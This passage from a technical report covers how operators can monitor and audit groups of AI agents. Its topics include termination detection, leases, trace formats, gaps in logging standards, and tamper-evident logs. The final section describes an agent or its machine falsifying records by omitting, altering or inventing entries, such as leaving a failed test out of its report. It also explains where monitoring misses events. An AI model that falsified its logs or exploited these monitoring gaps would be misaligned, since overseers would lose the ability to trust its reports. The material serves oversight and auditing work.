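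Mittal and colleagues prove that nothing weaker is sufficient, even when at most one process can crash. To see why, suppose D is the only agent still working and will never finish by itself. The group then terminates exactly when D crashes, so any method that correctly announces termination also correctly detects D's crash.

A perfect failure detector requires limits on delay that always hold, and agent groups rarely have them. An operator can instead switch off the machine of an agent that doesn't answer. If whoever controls the machine confirms that it is off, it no longer matters whether the agent had crashed or was only slow.

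Restarts are harder to handle, because if D was working when it crashed, it may come back and continue from its saved state. Freiling and colleagues show that a monitor that announces termination may be wrong if D returns, while one that waits for D may wait forever. They count a crashed process as finished if it was idle or will never restart, and prove that detecting this would require a failure detector that can predict the future.

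Even a monitor that may withdraw its announcement a limited number of times is impossible if some processes keep crashing and restarting forever, but it can work if every process eventually stays up or stays down.

Unlike the monitor in this proof, operators may be able to decide whether D restarts. They should therefore turn off automatic restarts before counting the stopped agents. Otherwise, a scheduler that replaces failed agents could treat a successful stop as a failure and start the agents again.

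### Agents outside the count

Termination detection relies on a *closed-world assumption*, which is that the method covers every agent and every message that can start work. Dijkstra and Scholten assume that all work starts from one place and that no other agent starts on its own.

Suppose D writes a job into a shared calendar, and a separate program reads the calendar at 3 a.m. and starts agent F. The calendar is an unrecorded channel, so D doesn't count the job as a message. At midnight, P may correctly find that it awaits no signals, but F will still start work three hours later. An unregistered agent that somebody started by hand can also make P's conclusion false.

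An operator can't justify saying "no agents are running" by counting signals alone. A safer claim is that all the agents on a particular list have stopped, that the known schedulers have been off since a stated time, and that nobody has found any others. The operator can look for others by checking which processes are running on the machines and whether the account that pays for model calls is still being charged. These checks can reveal an agent missing from the list, but they can't rule out one that runs on a different machine and account.

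### Learning from elapsed time

In an asynchronous system, an operator can learn that a remote agent has stopped only through a chain of messages from the agent's side. Ben-Zvi and Moses show in *Beyond Lamport's happened-before* that if delays have known limits, the passage of time can be enough.

Suppose a stop order always reaches B within 5 seconds, and B's software always stops B within another 60 seconds. Then 65 seconds after sending the order, the operator knows that B has stopped, even without a reply.

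Other agents can use the same limits. Suppose C must restart a database, but only after B has stopped. The operator can send B the order to stop and send C a notice at the same time. If C waits 65 seconds after receiving the notice, it knows that B has stopped, although no chain of messages leads from B to C. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) analyses such combinations of messages and waiting times, and treats time as a second way for influence to spread.

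C may not need a clock. *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality* (2017) studies what processes can conclude from delay limits and the events they observe. If the notice to C always takes at least 70 seconds, C knows as soon as the notice arrives that B has stopped.

These conclusions are reliable only if the limits hold. If the network loses the order to B, the operator will wrongly believe after 65 seconds that B has stopped. An emergency stop should not depend on this reasoning alone, because the incident that prompted it may also have damaged the network or the software that carries out the order.

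### Leases

It is safer to let an agent's permissions expire unless somebody renews them, because a lost message then takes permissions away instead of leaving them in place. This is the principle of a *lease*, which gives its holder certain rights for a limited time and was introduced in *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989).

Leases were designed for computers that keep copies of files from a server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server must get the computer's approval before changing that file. If the computer doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change. The server can do this without determining whether the computer has crashed or only lost its connection.

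An operator can use the same idea for a credential that agents need to reach a database. Suppose the database server refuses the credential once its own clock has passed time *T*, and its clock differs from the monitor's by at most ε. Once the monitor's clock has passed *T* + ε, the server's clock must have passed *T*, so the operator can be sure that the server no longer accepts the credential. If *T* is 12:10:00 and ε is 50 ms, the operator can be sure just after the monitor's clock reads 12:10:00.05. If ε instead limits how far each clock can be from true time, the two clocks can differ by 2ε, so the operator has to wait until the monitor's clock has passed *T* + 2ε.

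The monitor doesn't need a reply from any agent, but it must verify that nobody has renewed the credential. If a separate program issues renewals, that program must first confirm that it has stopped issuing them.

No agent can use an expired credential, not even an unregistered agent or one that received a copy through an unrecorded channel. The monitor can therefore rule out access through this credential without a complete list of agents. An agent that holds a different, valid credential can still get in.

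Leases depend on sufficiently accurate clocks. In Gray and Cheriton's design, a server clock that runs too fast or a holder's clock that runs too slowly can make the server treat a lease as expired while its holder still relies on it. They regard such faults as much less common than crashes or lost messages. In the credential example, the danger is that the server's clock falls more than ε behind and the server accepts the credential after the monitor has treated it as expired. The agents' clocks don't matter as long as the server enforces the expiry.

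Operators must also choose how long a lease lasts. A short lease ends access sooner after the last renewal but requires more renewals. For 1,200 agents that each renew once per term, a ten-second lease means about 120 renewals a second, and a five-minute lease means 4. If the program that issues renewals fails for longer than the lease lasts, healthy agents lose access too. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis of an unshared file, ten-second leases cut the traffic for checking copies to 10% of its level without leases, and longer leases saved little more.

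An expired lease limits what agents are authorised to do, but it doesn't stop them. An agent without a valid credential may continue to call its model, message other agents and use data it has already copied. If the server checks credentials only when a connection opens, the agent may also keep using an old connection. To prevent this, the server should check every request or close such connections at time *T*.

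Requests the server accepted before *T* may still take effect afterwards. For example, a bank may accept a payment order one second before the credential expires and carry it out overnight. To know that no more payments will follow, the operator has to ask the bank for a list of pending orders and cancel them, or wait for the longest time the bank can take to process an order.

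## What do the logs of current agent systems record, and what do they miss?

The methods described so far require a record of who sent and received each message, and in what order. Most agent systems instead record *traces*, which engineers first used to find slow or broken steps in web services. A trace is a set of records that share an identifier and describe one task. Each record, or *span*, covers one piece of work, such as a model call, and gives its start and end times.

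### One task through three agents

Cisco's *Building distributed multi-framework, multi-agent solutions* (2025) describes an application in which one service coordinated the work, a second wrote code and a third reviewed it. Each service used a different agent framework, and each framework recorded its own part of a task without connecting it to the others. The engineers linked these records by having the coordinator send its trace identifier and current span identifier with every request.

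In a simplified version, agent A asks B to write a sorting function and then asks C to review it. The table leaves out A's own model calls.

| Span | Agent | Work | Parent | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Whole task | none | 12:00:00 | 12:01:41 |
| 2 | A | Call to B | 1 | 12:00:08 | 12:00:51 |
| 3 | B | Write the function | 2 | 12:00:09 | 12:00:50 |
| 4 | B | Model call | 3 | 12:00:09 | 12:00:47 |
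| 5 | B | Tool call: save the file | 3 | 12:00:48 | 12:00:49 |
| 6 | A | Call to C | 1 | 12:00:52 | 12:01:40 |
| 7 | C | Review the function | 6 | 12:00:53 | 12:01:39 |
| 8 | C | Tool call: read the file | 7 | 12:00:54 | 12:00:55 |
| 9 | C | Model call | 7 | 12:00:56 | 12:01:38 |

The identifiers usually travel between machines in the format of W3C Trace Context, a web standard. Its main field, `traceparent`, looks like this:

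`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four parts are the format's version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the sender's current span and a set of flags. The flag 01 means the sender may have recorded the trace. When A calls B, A puts the identifier of span 2 in the third part. B gives its own span a new identifier, keeps the trace identifier and records span 2 as the parent. If B calls another service, it sends the same trace identifier with one of its own span identifiers. The field stays 55 characters long however many agents the task passes through, because each agent receives only its immediate parent's identifier.

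### What a parent link proves

B could record span 2 as the parent of span 3 only after receiving span 2's identifier from A. Span 2 therefore started before span 3, even if B's clock is slow and its log shows an earlier time for span 3. The link doesn't show when either span ended. If A doesn't wait for an answer, B may keep working long after A's call has ended.

Parent links alone don't show whether B saved the file before C read it, because spans 5 and 8 are on different branches. But A's own history shows that A received B's reply before it called C, so if B saved the file before replying, a chain of events leads from the save to the read. If A had called B and C at the same time, there would be no such chain.

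A span has only one parent, but an event can depend on many earlier events. An agent that combines ten reports, for example, depends on all ten senders. OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind the most widely used tracing format, lets a span carry *links* to other spans, but the agent's software has to add them. Without a link, a warning from an unrelated task can change C's review and leave no sign in this trace.

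Shared files cause the same problem. Suppose an agent D, working on another task, changes the file just after B saves it. C then reviews D's version, but anyone reading the trace would assume that C reviewed B's. Readers could spot the mistake if the spans included the file's version numbers. If the file store also kept the identifier of the span that wrote each version, C's software could add a link to D's span. Memory stores and outside services act as unrecorded channels unless similar records are kept for them.

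Traces can also leave out whose authority an agent was using. If two people have each given B permission to delete records, a trace that contains every call may show a deletion but not whose permission B relied on. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out this gap in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* and propose sending a delegation identifier along with the trace identifiers. Their paper proposes an architecture and gives no test results, but the identifier would be easy to add.

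### What the standards require

#### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry publishes *semantic conventions*, agreed names for the contents of spans. Its conventions for generative AI were still unfinished in late 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, marked them as "Development", and had made no official release from there by 21 August.

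OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions changed in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, and one change renamed the field that identifies the model's provider (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* tells makers of existing recording software not to switch to newer conventions by default. Two agents in one group may therefore record the same provider under different field names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent.

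The conventions also need someone to implement them in each agent framework by finding the right points to record, connecting them to the agreed names and keeping up with changes to the framework. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes this as substantial work for every new framework and reports testing whether AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the results. An operator therefore can't assume that a framework with OpenTelemetry support records every step.

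#### Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to give tasks to other agents. The table shows what MCP's *Overview* (2026) and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* define for the messages that matter most to a monitor.

| Message | Required | Optional | No standard field |
|---|---|---|---|
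| MCP request | Request identifier, method, protocol version, client's capabilities | Trace context, client's name and version | Time, event number |
| A2A message | Message identifier, role, content | Task and context identifiers, related tasks, metadata | Trace identifier, time, event number |
| A2A status update | Task and context identifiers, task's state | Time, attached message, metadata | Trace identifier, event number |

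The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves the name `traceparent` for trace context. A request may leave it out, but if it is present, it must follow the W3C format. The proposal behind this rule mostly documented what some software already did. MCP contributors wanted a fixed name because traces would break if programs used different names for the identifier.

An MCP request identifier is a poor substitute for a trace identifier. It only has to differ from the identifiers of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can reuse the number 2 once its first request with that number has been answered. One-way notifications have no request identifier. The monitor can't group requests by connection either, because one connection may carry requests from unrelated tasks.

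A2A messages have no trace field. The protocol's older guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, recommends sending the W3C trace identifiers in the web request's headers, so a log that saves only the messages will omit them. The sender's identity also has to come from the web request, because the role field in a message distinguishes only the client from the server.

A2A has stricter rules on order. An agent must deliver its updates to everyone following a task in the order it generated them. This gives the monitor part of one agent's local history. But a client that disconnects may miss updates without noticing, because the updates aren't numbered. The agent also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so a monitor that downloads the history later can't assume it is complete.

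Two optional extensions add tracing to A2A. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which an agent returns a list of its tool calls and its calls to other agents, whose own lists can be nested inside it. In Aion's extension, the client sends trace identifiers to the remote agent, which should not return any in its response. This works well if both agents send their spans to a system that the monitor can search. If the agents belong to companies that don't share such a system, a returned list is more useful, although the client has to trust the remote agent's account of its own work.

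### How records get lost

#### Sampling

Large services often keep only a sample of their traces. Usually the first service decides whether to keep a trace at the start of the task, and passes the decision on in the flags of `traceparent` so that the other services keep or drop the same trace.

Sampling traces independently can preserve single tasks but lose the connections between them. Suppose one task overwrites a file that another needs, and the system keeps each trace with a probability of 1%. The probability of keeping both is 0.01 × 0.01, so out of 10,000 such conflicts, the operator can expect to have both traces for one, a single trace for 198, and neither for 9,801.

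The system can avoid this by deciding which traces to keep based on something the tasks share, such as their project. It converts the project's identifier into an effectively random number and keeps all the project's traces if that number falls in the lowest 1%. The operator then has both sides of about one conflict in 100, but no traces from the other 99% of projects.

Other systems wait until a task ends and keep its record if the task failed or took unusually long. This helps with crashes but would probably miss the agent that booked a flight for an outdated date, because neither agent in that example reported an error.

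Operators of language-model agents should keep every span and save space by storing less text. Google's tracing system, Dapper, at first kept about one trace in 1,024, for two reasons that don't apply well to these agents. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) reported that tracing every request increased the average response time of a web search cluster by 16%, but writing a span takes very little time compared with a model call. They also argued that anything important in a busy service would happen often enough to appear in the sample, but a serious incident with agents may happen only once.

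Records can also arrive late. Half of Dapper's data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2% could take many hours. A gap in a recent trace may therefore be filled when later records arrive.

#### Crashes

Tracing software normally sends a span only after the work it describes has ended. If B's machine crashes at 12:00:30, spans 3 and 4 are never sent, and the only sign of B's work is A's record of the call. The span for a long step that goes wrong is therefore especially likely to be missing.

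Finished spans can also be lost, because the software sends them in batches. By default, OpenTelemetry's standard batch processor waits up to five seconds between batches and drops new spans if 2,048 are already waiting. If B's machine crashes just after B saves the file, the new version exists but the trace may not contain the save.

Parent links reveal a missing span only if one of its children has arrived. If span 3 is lost, span 5 still refers to it as its parent, but if span 5 is lost, no other span refers to it. Each agent can make such gaps visible by numbering its events, as in the method of Kekatos and colleagues. It should also send a short record when a step begins, so that a crash leaves an unfinished step in the log instead of nothing.

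#### Company boundaries

W3C Trace Context lets a service start a new trace when it receives a request, which a company may do if it doesn't trust outside identifiers. The caller's spans and the company's spans then have different trace identifiers. If the companies use A2A, they can still match their logs by task identifier, because the remote agent has to create one for each task and return it.

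Agent operators must also be willing to share their logs. The A2A protocol treats each agent as opaque, so the client can't access its memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that version 1.0 of the protocol lets a client list its tasks, so it can find work whose identifiers it has lost. The list contains only tasks the client has permission to see, so it may leave out work that the remote agent has passed to other agents.

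#### Redaction

A model's input may contain passwords, medical details or a customer's messages, so operators often remove text from traces or never record it. OpenTelemetry makes recording this text optional. Without the text, the trace can show that C's model call used 6,000 tokens but not whether those tokens included a warning from D.

An operator can keep some of the evidence by storing a *keyed hash*, a short code calculated from the text and a secret key. Identical texts produce identical codes, so the monitor can check whether B received exactly what A sent. If the code didn't depend on a secret key, anyone could identify short texts, such as names, by guessing them and comparing the codes. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, so hashes can't show whether C used D's warning in different words.

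### Records made outside the agent framework

The framework that runs an agent can easily record what the model received and which tool it chose, but it has much less information about what the tool then did. For example, it may record "run the tests" as a single tool call even if the test program starts twenty other programs and one of them uploads a file. Other components can record what the framework misses.

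| Recorder | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Context, model calls and choice of tools | Programs that a tool starts |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections on one machine | The task behind an action, and effects on other machines |
| Network gateway | All requests that pass through it, timed by its own clock | Local actions, and connections that bypass it |
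| Tool server | Requests it received and their effects | What led the agent to make them |

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these views. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs in the operating system's core. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption or after decryption, and records the programs the agent starts and the files they open. To match an action with a model response, it checks which program started which, how close together in time the events were and whether they contain the same text. The overhead was below 3%, and the agent's code didn't have to change. The matches are inferences, though, and could be wrong when several agents do similar work on one machine. The method was tested with coding agents, and those tests aren't enough to determine what share of actions it would capture in a group spread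 over many machines.

A gateway can join an existing trace by reading the trace identifier in the incoming request. The gateway that IBM documents does this, then records its own span and passes the trace context on to the tool server. A newer rule makes such recording easier because it requires important fields of Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests to be copied into HTTP headers, where MCP gateways and monitoring tools can read them without opening the message. The client name in an MCP request is self-reported, so the gateway should also record which credential the client used.

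A second recorder also lets an operator measure how much the first one loses. Suppose the gateway recorded 10,000 tool calls in a day and the framework recorded 9,750, of which 9,700 appear in both logs. The framework missed 300 (3%) of the calls the gateway recorded, and the gateway missed 50 of the calls the framework recorded. If the two lose records independently, an estimated 300 × 50 ÷ 9,700, or about 1.5, calls are missing from both logs.

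That estimate can be far too low if the same cause leaves gaps in both logs. For example, an agent that starts a program outside the framework and connects directly to a server may appear in neither. Agreement between two logs is also weaker evidence if the same person can change both, which is one reason to make logs tamper-evident.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, identify substantial changes to the system, and monitor its operation. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so a group of agents that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while one that edits software usually would not.

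The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Providers and users of these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

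Article 12 lists minimum log contents, including the start and end time of each use, only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It sets no rule for ordering events from different machines, doesn't specify how accurate clocks must be, and doesn't require a way to detect missing records. A log could therefore satisfy the wording of the Article and still not show which of two agents acted first.

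### Which fields to record

The fields below would let a monitor use most of the methods described so far. The sizes are rough estimates before compression.

| Field | What it helps to establish | Size per event | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier and event number | Whether a record is missing | 24 bytes | Low |
| Trace, span and parent identifiers | Which task an event belongs to and what started it | 32 bytes | Low |
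| Message identifier, at both sending and receipt | Order of events, and messages in transit | 16 bytes | Shows who communicates with whom |
| Start and end times, with clock uncertainty | Whether two actions could have overlapped | 20 bytes | May show when people work |
| Item read or written, and its version | Influence through shared files and stores | 50 bytes | Names may identify customers |
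| Credential and delegation identifiers | Whose authority an agent used | 32 bytes | Connects actions to a person |
| Identifiers of everything in the context | What could have influenced a model call | 16 bytes per item | Shows what an agent has read |
| Full text of inputs and outputs | What an agent was told and how it responded | Kilobytes or more | High |

Starting or ending a sub-agent should count as an event too.

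The first six fields take up 174 bytes per event, or about 3 GB a day for 1,200 agents that each produce ten events a minute. A vector clock on every event would add about 83 GB a day, but the monitor doesn't need vector clocks if the logs survive.

Text takes far more space. If each agent makes two model calls a minute and each call has a context of 400 KB, storing every context in full takes about 1.4 TB a day. Most of that is repetition, because each call usually includes the earlier messages. If only 4 KB is new in each call, storing each piece once and referring to it by its identifier reduces the total to about 14 GB a day.

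Privacy is then a stronger reason than storage to limit the text. An operator can keep the text in a separate store that fewer people are authorised to read and, where the law allows, delete it sooner than the other fields. After deletion, an investigator can still establish that D's warning was in C's context before the review began, but can no longer read the warning itself.

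## What can be established when an agent or machine falsifies its records?

A log with all the recommended fields is still only as reliable as whoever writes and stores it. The methods described so far assume that logged sends and receipts are true. A Byzantine participant can make them false in four ways:

- *Omission*: something happened, but the log has no entry for it.
- *Alteration*: an entry gives the wrong details or the wrong order.
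- *Invention*: an entry describes something that never happened.
- *Contradiction*: different readers get different versions of the same history.

An agent can do all four in what it writes itself. For example, it can leave a failed test out of its report, or tell two other agents different things. But it can't change the framework's log of its messages and tool calls unless it controls the machine or has permission to write to that log.

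| What is under dishonest control | Records at risk | Records that remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only | Its own messages and summaries | The framework's log |
| The agent's machine | Everything that software on the machine records | Logs from other machines, gateways and tool servers |
| The log store | Entries already stored, and the version each reader sees | Copies and hashes kept elsewhere |

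A missing entry doesn't prove dishonesty, since honest crashes also lose records.

### Order of events when a participant may lie

Suppose A sends B some credits, and B sends C a request. If B received the credits before it sent the request, A's transfer happened before C's receipt of the request. But only B observed the order of its own two steps, and A's and C's records can be the same either way. If B falsely reports that it sent the request first, an investigator misses a real connection (a *false negative*). If B falsely reports that it received the credits first, the investigator finds a connection that didn't exist (a *false positive*).

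*Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2025) proves that no algorithm can rule out such errors in an asynchronous system with even one Byzantine process. In its model, every process can message every other, and each channel keeps its messages in order. A Byzantine process may do anything except impersonate another process or create new ones. An honest process collects every process's history and tries to determine which events happened before one of its own, succeeding only if it is right about every event. The proof shows that a method that always succeeded would also let the processes reach agreement, which Fischer and colleagues proved impossible.

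Even an investigator who knows that B gives false reports can't tell whether B hid a real connection or no connection existed.

Some methods remove part of the uncertainty:

| Setting | False connections | Missed connections |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, direct messages | Possible | Possible |
| Asynchronous, reliable broadcast | Prevented if fewer than a third of processes are Byzantine | Possible |
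| Asynchronous, encrypted messages sent by reliable broadcast | Prevented under the same condition | Possible |
| Synchronous, several copies of each process | Prevented | Prevented |
| Synchronous, communication in rounds | Prevented | Prevented if there are no unrecorded channels |

*Reliable broadcast* ensures that if one honest process receives a message, all of them eventually do. Each message B broadcasts must list the messages B has received since its previous broadcast, and the other processes accept a listed receipt only if they have received that message too. B therefore can't add A's transfer to the history of a request it has already sent. But nothing can force B to list a receipt, so it can still hide a real connection. Encryption lets agents use this method for private messages, but outsiders then can't check whether the encrypted content makes sense.

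None of the asynchronous methods can verify an event that only one agent observed. If B claims to have read a document on its own machine, there may be nothing to confirm or refute the claim.

A weaker guarantee is possible even without cryptography. If some chain of messages between two events runs only through honest agents, those agents can pass on their histories so that the investigator finds the chain. But in practice the investigator can't tell which chains contain only honest agents.

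*Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024) describes the two synchronous methods. One replaces each process with 3*t* + 1 copies, where *t* is the number of dishonest copies the method can tolerate, and accepts only events that at least *t* + 1 copies report. With *t* = 1, a group of 1,200 agents would need 4,800 copies. The copies must also respond identically to the same messages, which language models generally don't. The other method sends all messages in rounds and needs no copies, but it can't verify events that only one agent observed. It also assumes there are no unrecorded channels, but agents that share files or browse the web have many.

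When agents may be dishonest, an investigator should therefore be even more cautious about a finding that two events were concurrent. A finding that one event happened before the other also needs support if every chain between them depends on reports from a suspected agent. Kshemkalyani and Misra's *Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems* extends the analysis to snapshots, termination detection and conditions across several processes.

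### Detecting later changes to a log

Cryptography is more effective at protecting entries after someone has written them. Suppose A's log has four entries:

1. A reads its task.
2. A sends B 20 credits.
3. A edits a shared file.
4. A reports that it has finished.

A *hash* is a short code calculated from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

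h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3), h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4)

The log store signs h₄, and an auditor keeps it. If someone later changes the 20 credits to 10, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. The recalculated h₄ no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect. This works only if someone outside the log store keeps h₄, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the log with.

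To check entry 2 against h₄, the auditor needs h₁ and every entry from 2 onwards. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduce this work with a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. If L₁ to L₄ are the hashes of the four entries, the tree is:

P = H(L₁, L₂), Q = H(L₃, L₄), root = H(P, Q)

The auditor now keeps the signed root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the store provides the entry, L₁ and Q. The auditor calculates L₂, then P, then the root, and compares it with the signed root. Doubling the log adds about one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 KB to prove that a randomly chosen entry was present, while a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes.

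The auditor can also use the tree to verify that a log has only grown. When A's log had three entries, its root was H(P, H(L₃, empty)). If the store provides P, L₃ and L₄, the auditor can calculate both the old root and the new one. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries haven't changed.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, and 1,200 agents each producing ten events a minute generate only 200 a second.

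Neither structure can show that an entry was true when A wrote it. If A sent 10 credits and recorded 20, the hashes protect the wrong figure. If A never recorded its edit of the file, the other three entries still form a valid chain and a valid tree.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the software around the model record false information. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

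### Exposing contradictory histories

A compromised log store could give one monitor a log in which A edited the shared file and another monitor a log in which A only read it. Each log would have valid hashes and a valid signature, so neither monitor could detect the contradiction alone.

Monitors can detect that a store has signed two histories by comparing the signed roots it gave them. Two different roots for a log of four entries prove that it did. If one monitor has a root for three entries and another has a root for four, they can ask the store to prove that the shorter log grew into the longer one. The store can't do so if the first three entries differ. If it provides no proof, the monitors know that something is wrong, but not which version is true.

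*Witnesses* are the parties that collect and compare roots. Crosby and Wallach have clients send each new root to auditors immediately and assume that at least one auditor is honest. The auditors can divide the work, but every root must have some chance of being audited. Witnesses that can't reach one another can't detect a contradiction until the connection returns.

Publishing the roots where everyone sees the same version also works. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) takes a related approach, anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain. A blockchain can establish when a record existed and what it contained, but not whether the record is true.

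### Checking each other's logs with PeerReview

Hashes protect a log, but someone still has to check whether the recorded behaviour was correct. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system in which computers, called nodes, check one another:

1. Each node records every message it sends or receives in a hash chain. The sender attaches a signed hash of its log to the message, and the receiver returns one with its acknowledgement. Each now has proof that the other logged the message.
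2. Every node has several witnesses. They collect its signed hashes and ask for the log entries that connect them. A node with two contradictory logs can't provide a single history that fits all the hashes.
3. The witnesses restart a reference copy of the node's program from a saved state, give it the logged inputs, and compare its outputs with the log.

In one example, B has 10 units of a resource to lend, and it grants 5 to C and then 8 to A before C has returned any. Each grant looks valid to its recipient, and B could keep separate logs for A and C. Once witnesses compare the signed hashes from both, B has to provide one log that contains both grants, and that log shows 13 units on loan.

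#### What PeerReview guarantees

A node is *exposed* if others have proof of its misbehaviour. It is *suspected* if it hasn't answered a valid request.

| Fault | Eventual result |
|---|---|
| A node breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest node, directly or through other messages | Every honest node exposes or permanently suspects the faulty node or a faulty accomplice |
| A node never acknowledges a message from an honest node | Every honest node permanently suspects it, without proof |
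| A fault affects no messages, or only faulty nodes can observe it | Nobody detects it |

An *accomplice* is a faulty node that passes on the effects of another node's fault and may hide their source. Honest nodes never expose one another, and they withdraw a suspicion when the missing answer arrives. PeerReview has no deadline for detecting faults, so it can't stop a harmful action in time.

The system also can't detect a false report about the outside world, such as a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. It doesn't detect harmful actions that the protocol allows, either.

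The guarantee requires each node to be honest or have at least one honest witness. If up to 10% of 1,200 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 120 witnesses. If the operator accepts a 1% chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, six randomly chosen witnesses per node are enough, according to Haeberlen and colleagues' formula. With the full guarantee, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to hundreds of nodes.

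#### Why replay is harder with language models

PeerReview requires programs to be deterministic, and language models generally aren't. A witness that reruns a model on the same input may therefore get a different tool call even though the agent was honest. The witness may also lack access to the model, or the provider may have changed it.

An operator can avoid this problem by treating the model's reply as a recorded input and replaying only the software around it. The replay can show whether the software made the tool call in that reply and enforced its permission rules, but not whether the model gave that reply. To verify that, the witness needs a record from outside the agent's machine, such as the model provider's copy of the exchange.

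### Matching independent records

A receiver's log can help verify a sender's log, and a tool server's log can help verify an agent's. If A and B keep separate logs of a message from A to B, four combinations are possible:

| A's log | B's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Received | The message arrived, or both logs are false |
| Sent | Nothing | The message is late or lost, A invented it, or B hid it |
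| Nothing | Received | A hid it, or B invented it |
| Nothing | Nothing | There was no message, or both hid it |

Signatures rule out some kinds of falsification. If B has a message with A's valid signature, and only A can use A's key, then B didn't invent the message. If A has an acknowledgement signed by B, B can't credibly deny receiving the message.

If A and B collude, they can record the same false account, so matching logs are weaker evidence. For a payment, the bank's record is therefore a better check on A than a log from another agent on the same machine. Each additional independent record makes a false account harder to maintain, because whoever keeps that record must also agree to the false account.

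#### A worked example

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company claims that a person approved every email in which its agent sent an attachment outside the company in March. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

For one email, all three records agree. The approval came before the email was sent and covered the same recipient and attachment. For a second email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorization server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the company's claim. For a third email, neither the agent's log nor any surviving server record shows an approval, but the server's log for that hour is missing, so it is unknown whether the email was approved.

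To confirm the claim, an auditor would need a complete record of every email and an approval for each one. Matching the records still wouldn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

#### How well matching works in tests

Dai and colleagues tested whether a second record helps auditors detect false agent logs. They ran five coding agents on 14 tasks in a sandbox, which kept its own log of the agents' exchanges with the model and the processes they started. They then copied each suitable agent log and removed, rewrote or invented one item in the copy. The table shows how often different auditors flagged the changed and unchanged logs.

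| Auditor | Changed logs flagged | Unchanged logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading the agent's log | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reading the agent's log | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people, reading the agent's log | 37% | 10% |
| Program comparing both logs | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The program's figures come from separate runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers set the program's rules before those runs. In the same runs, the provider's stored copy of every model call also matched the sandbox's record exactly. In another test, on logs in five formats, the program detected 109 of 115 changes.

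The comparison also revealed an unplanned fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model requested several tools at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, but the resulting logs looked complete.

These results are good evidence that a second record catches omissions and inventions that careful readers miss. But the researchers controlled the sandbox and kept its log accurate, so the tests don't show what happens if someone falsifies both records. Each task also involved a single agent, not a group exchanging messages.

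### What signed and attested logs add

Dai and colleagues used language models to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had no protection of this kind, and the other three had only an append-only log written by that same software. Two models from different vendors agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and both rated none of the frameworks as fully meeting the standard.

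OpenClaw PRISM, a security layer for agents, protects its log with keyed hashes, links the entries in a chain and checks them against saved reference points (*OpenClaw PRISM* (2026)). Keyed hashes can reveal changes made by anyone without the key. But anyone with the key can create valid entries, so the hashes alone can't prove to an outsider who wrote an entry. Digital signatures are better for this because others can verify them without being able to create them.

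A log must also stay complete when many agents write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether anyone can alter the log afterwards.

Draft standards are beginning to require some of this protection. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force says agents' audit records must be tamper-evident. But Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient, and that no field can reveal an event nobody recorded.

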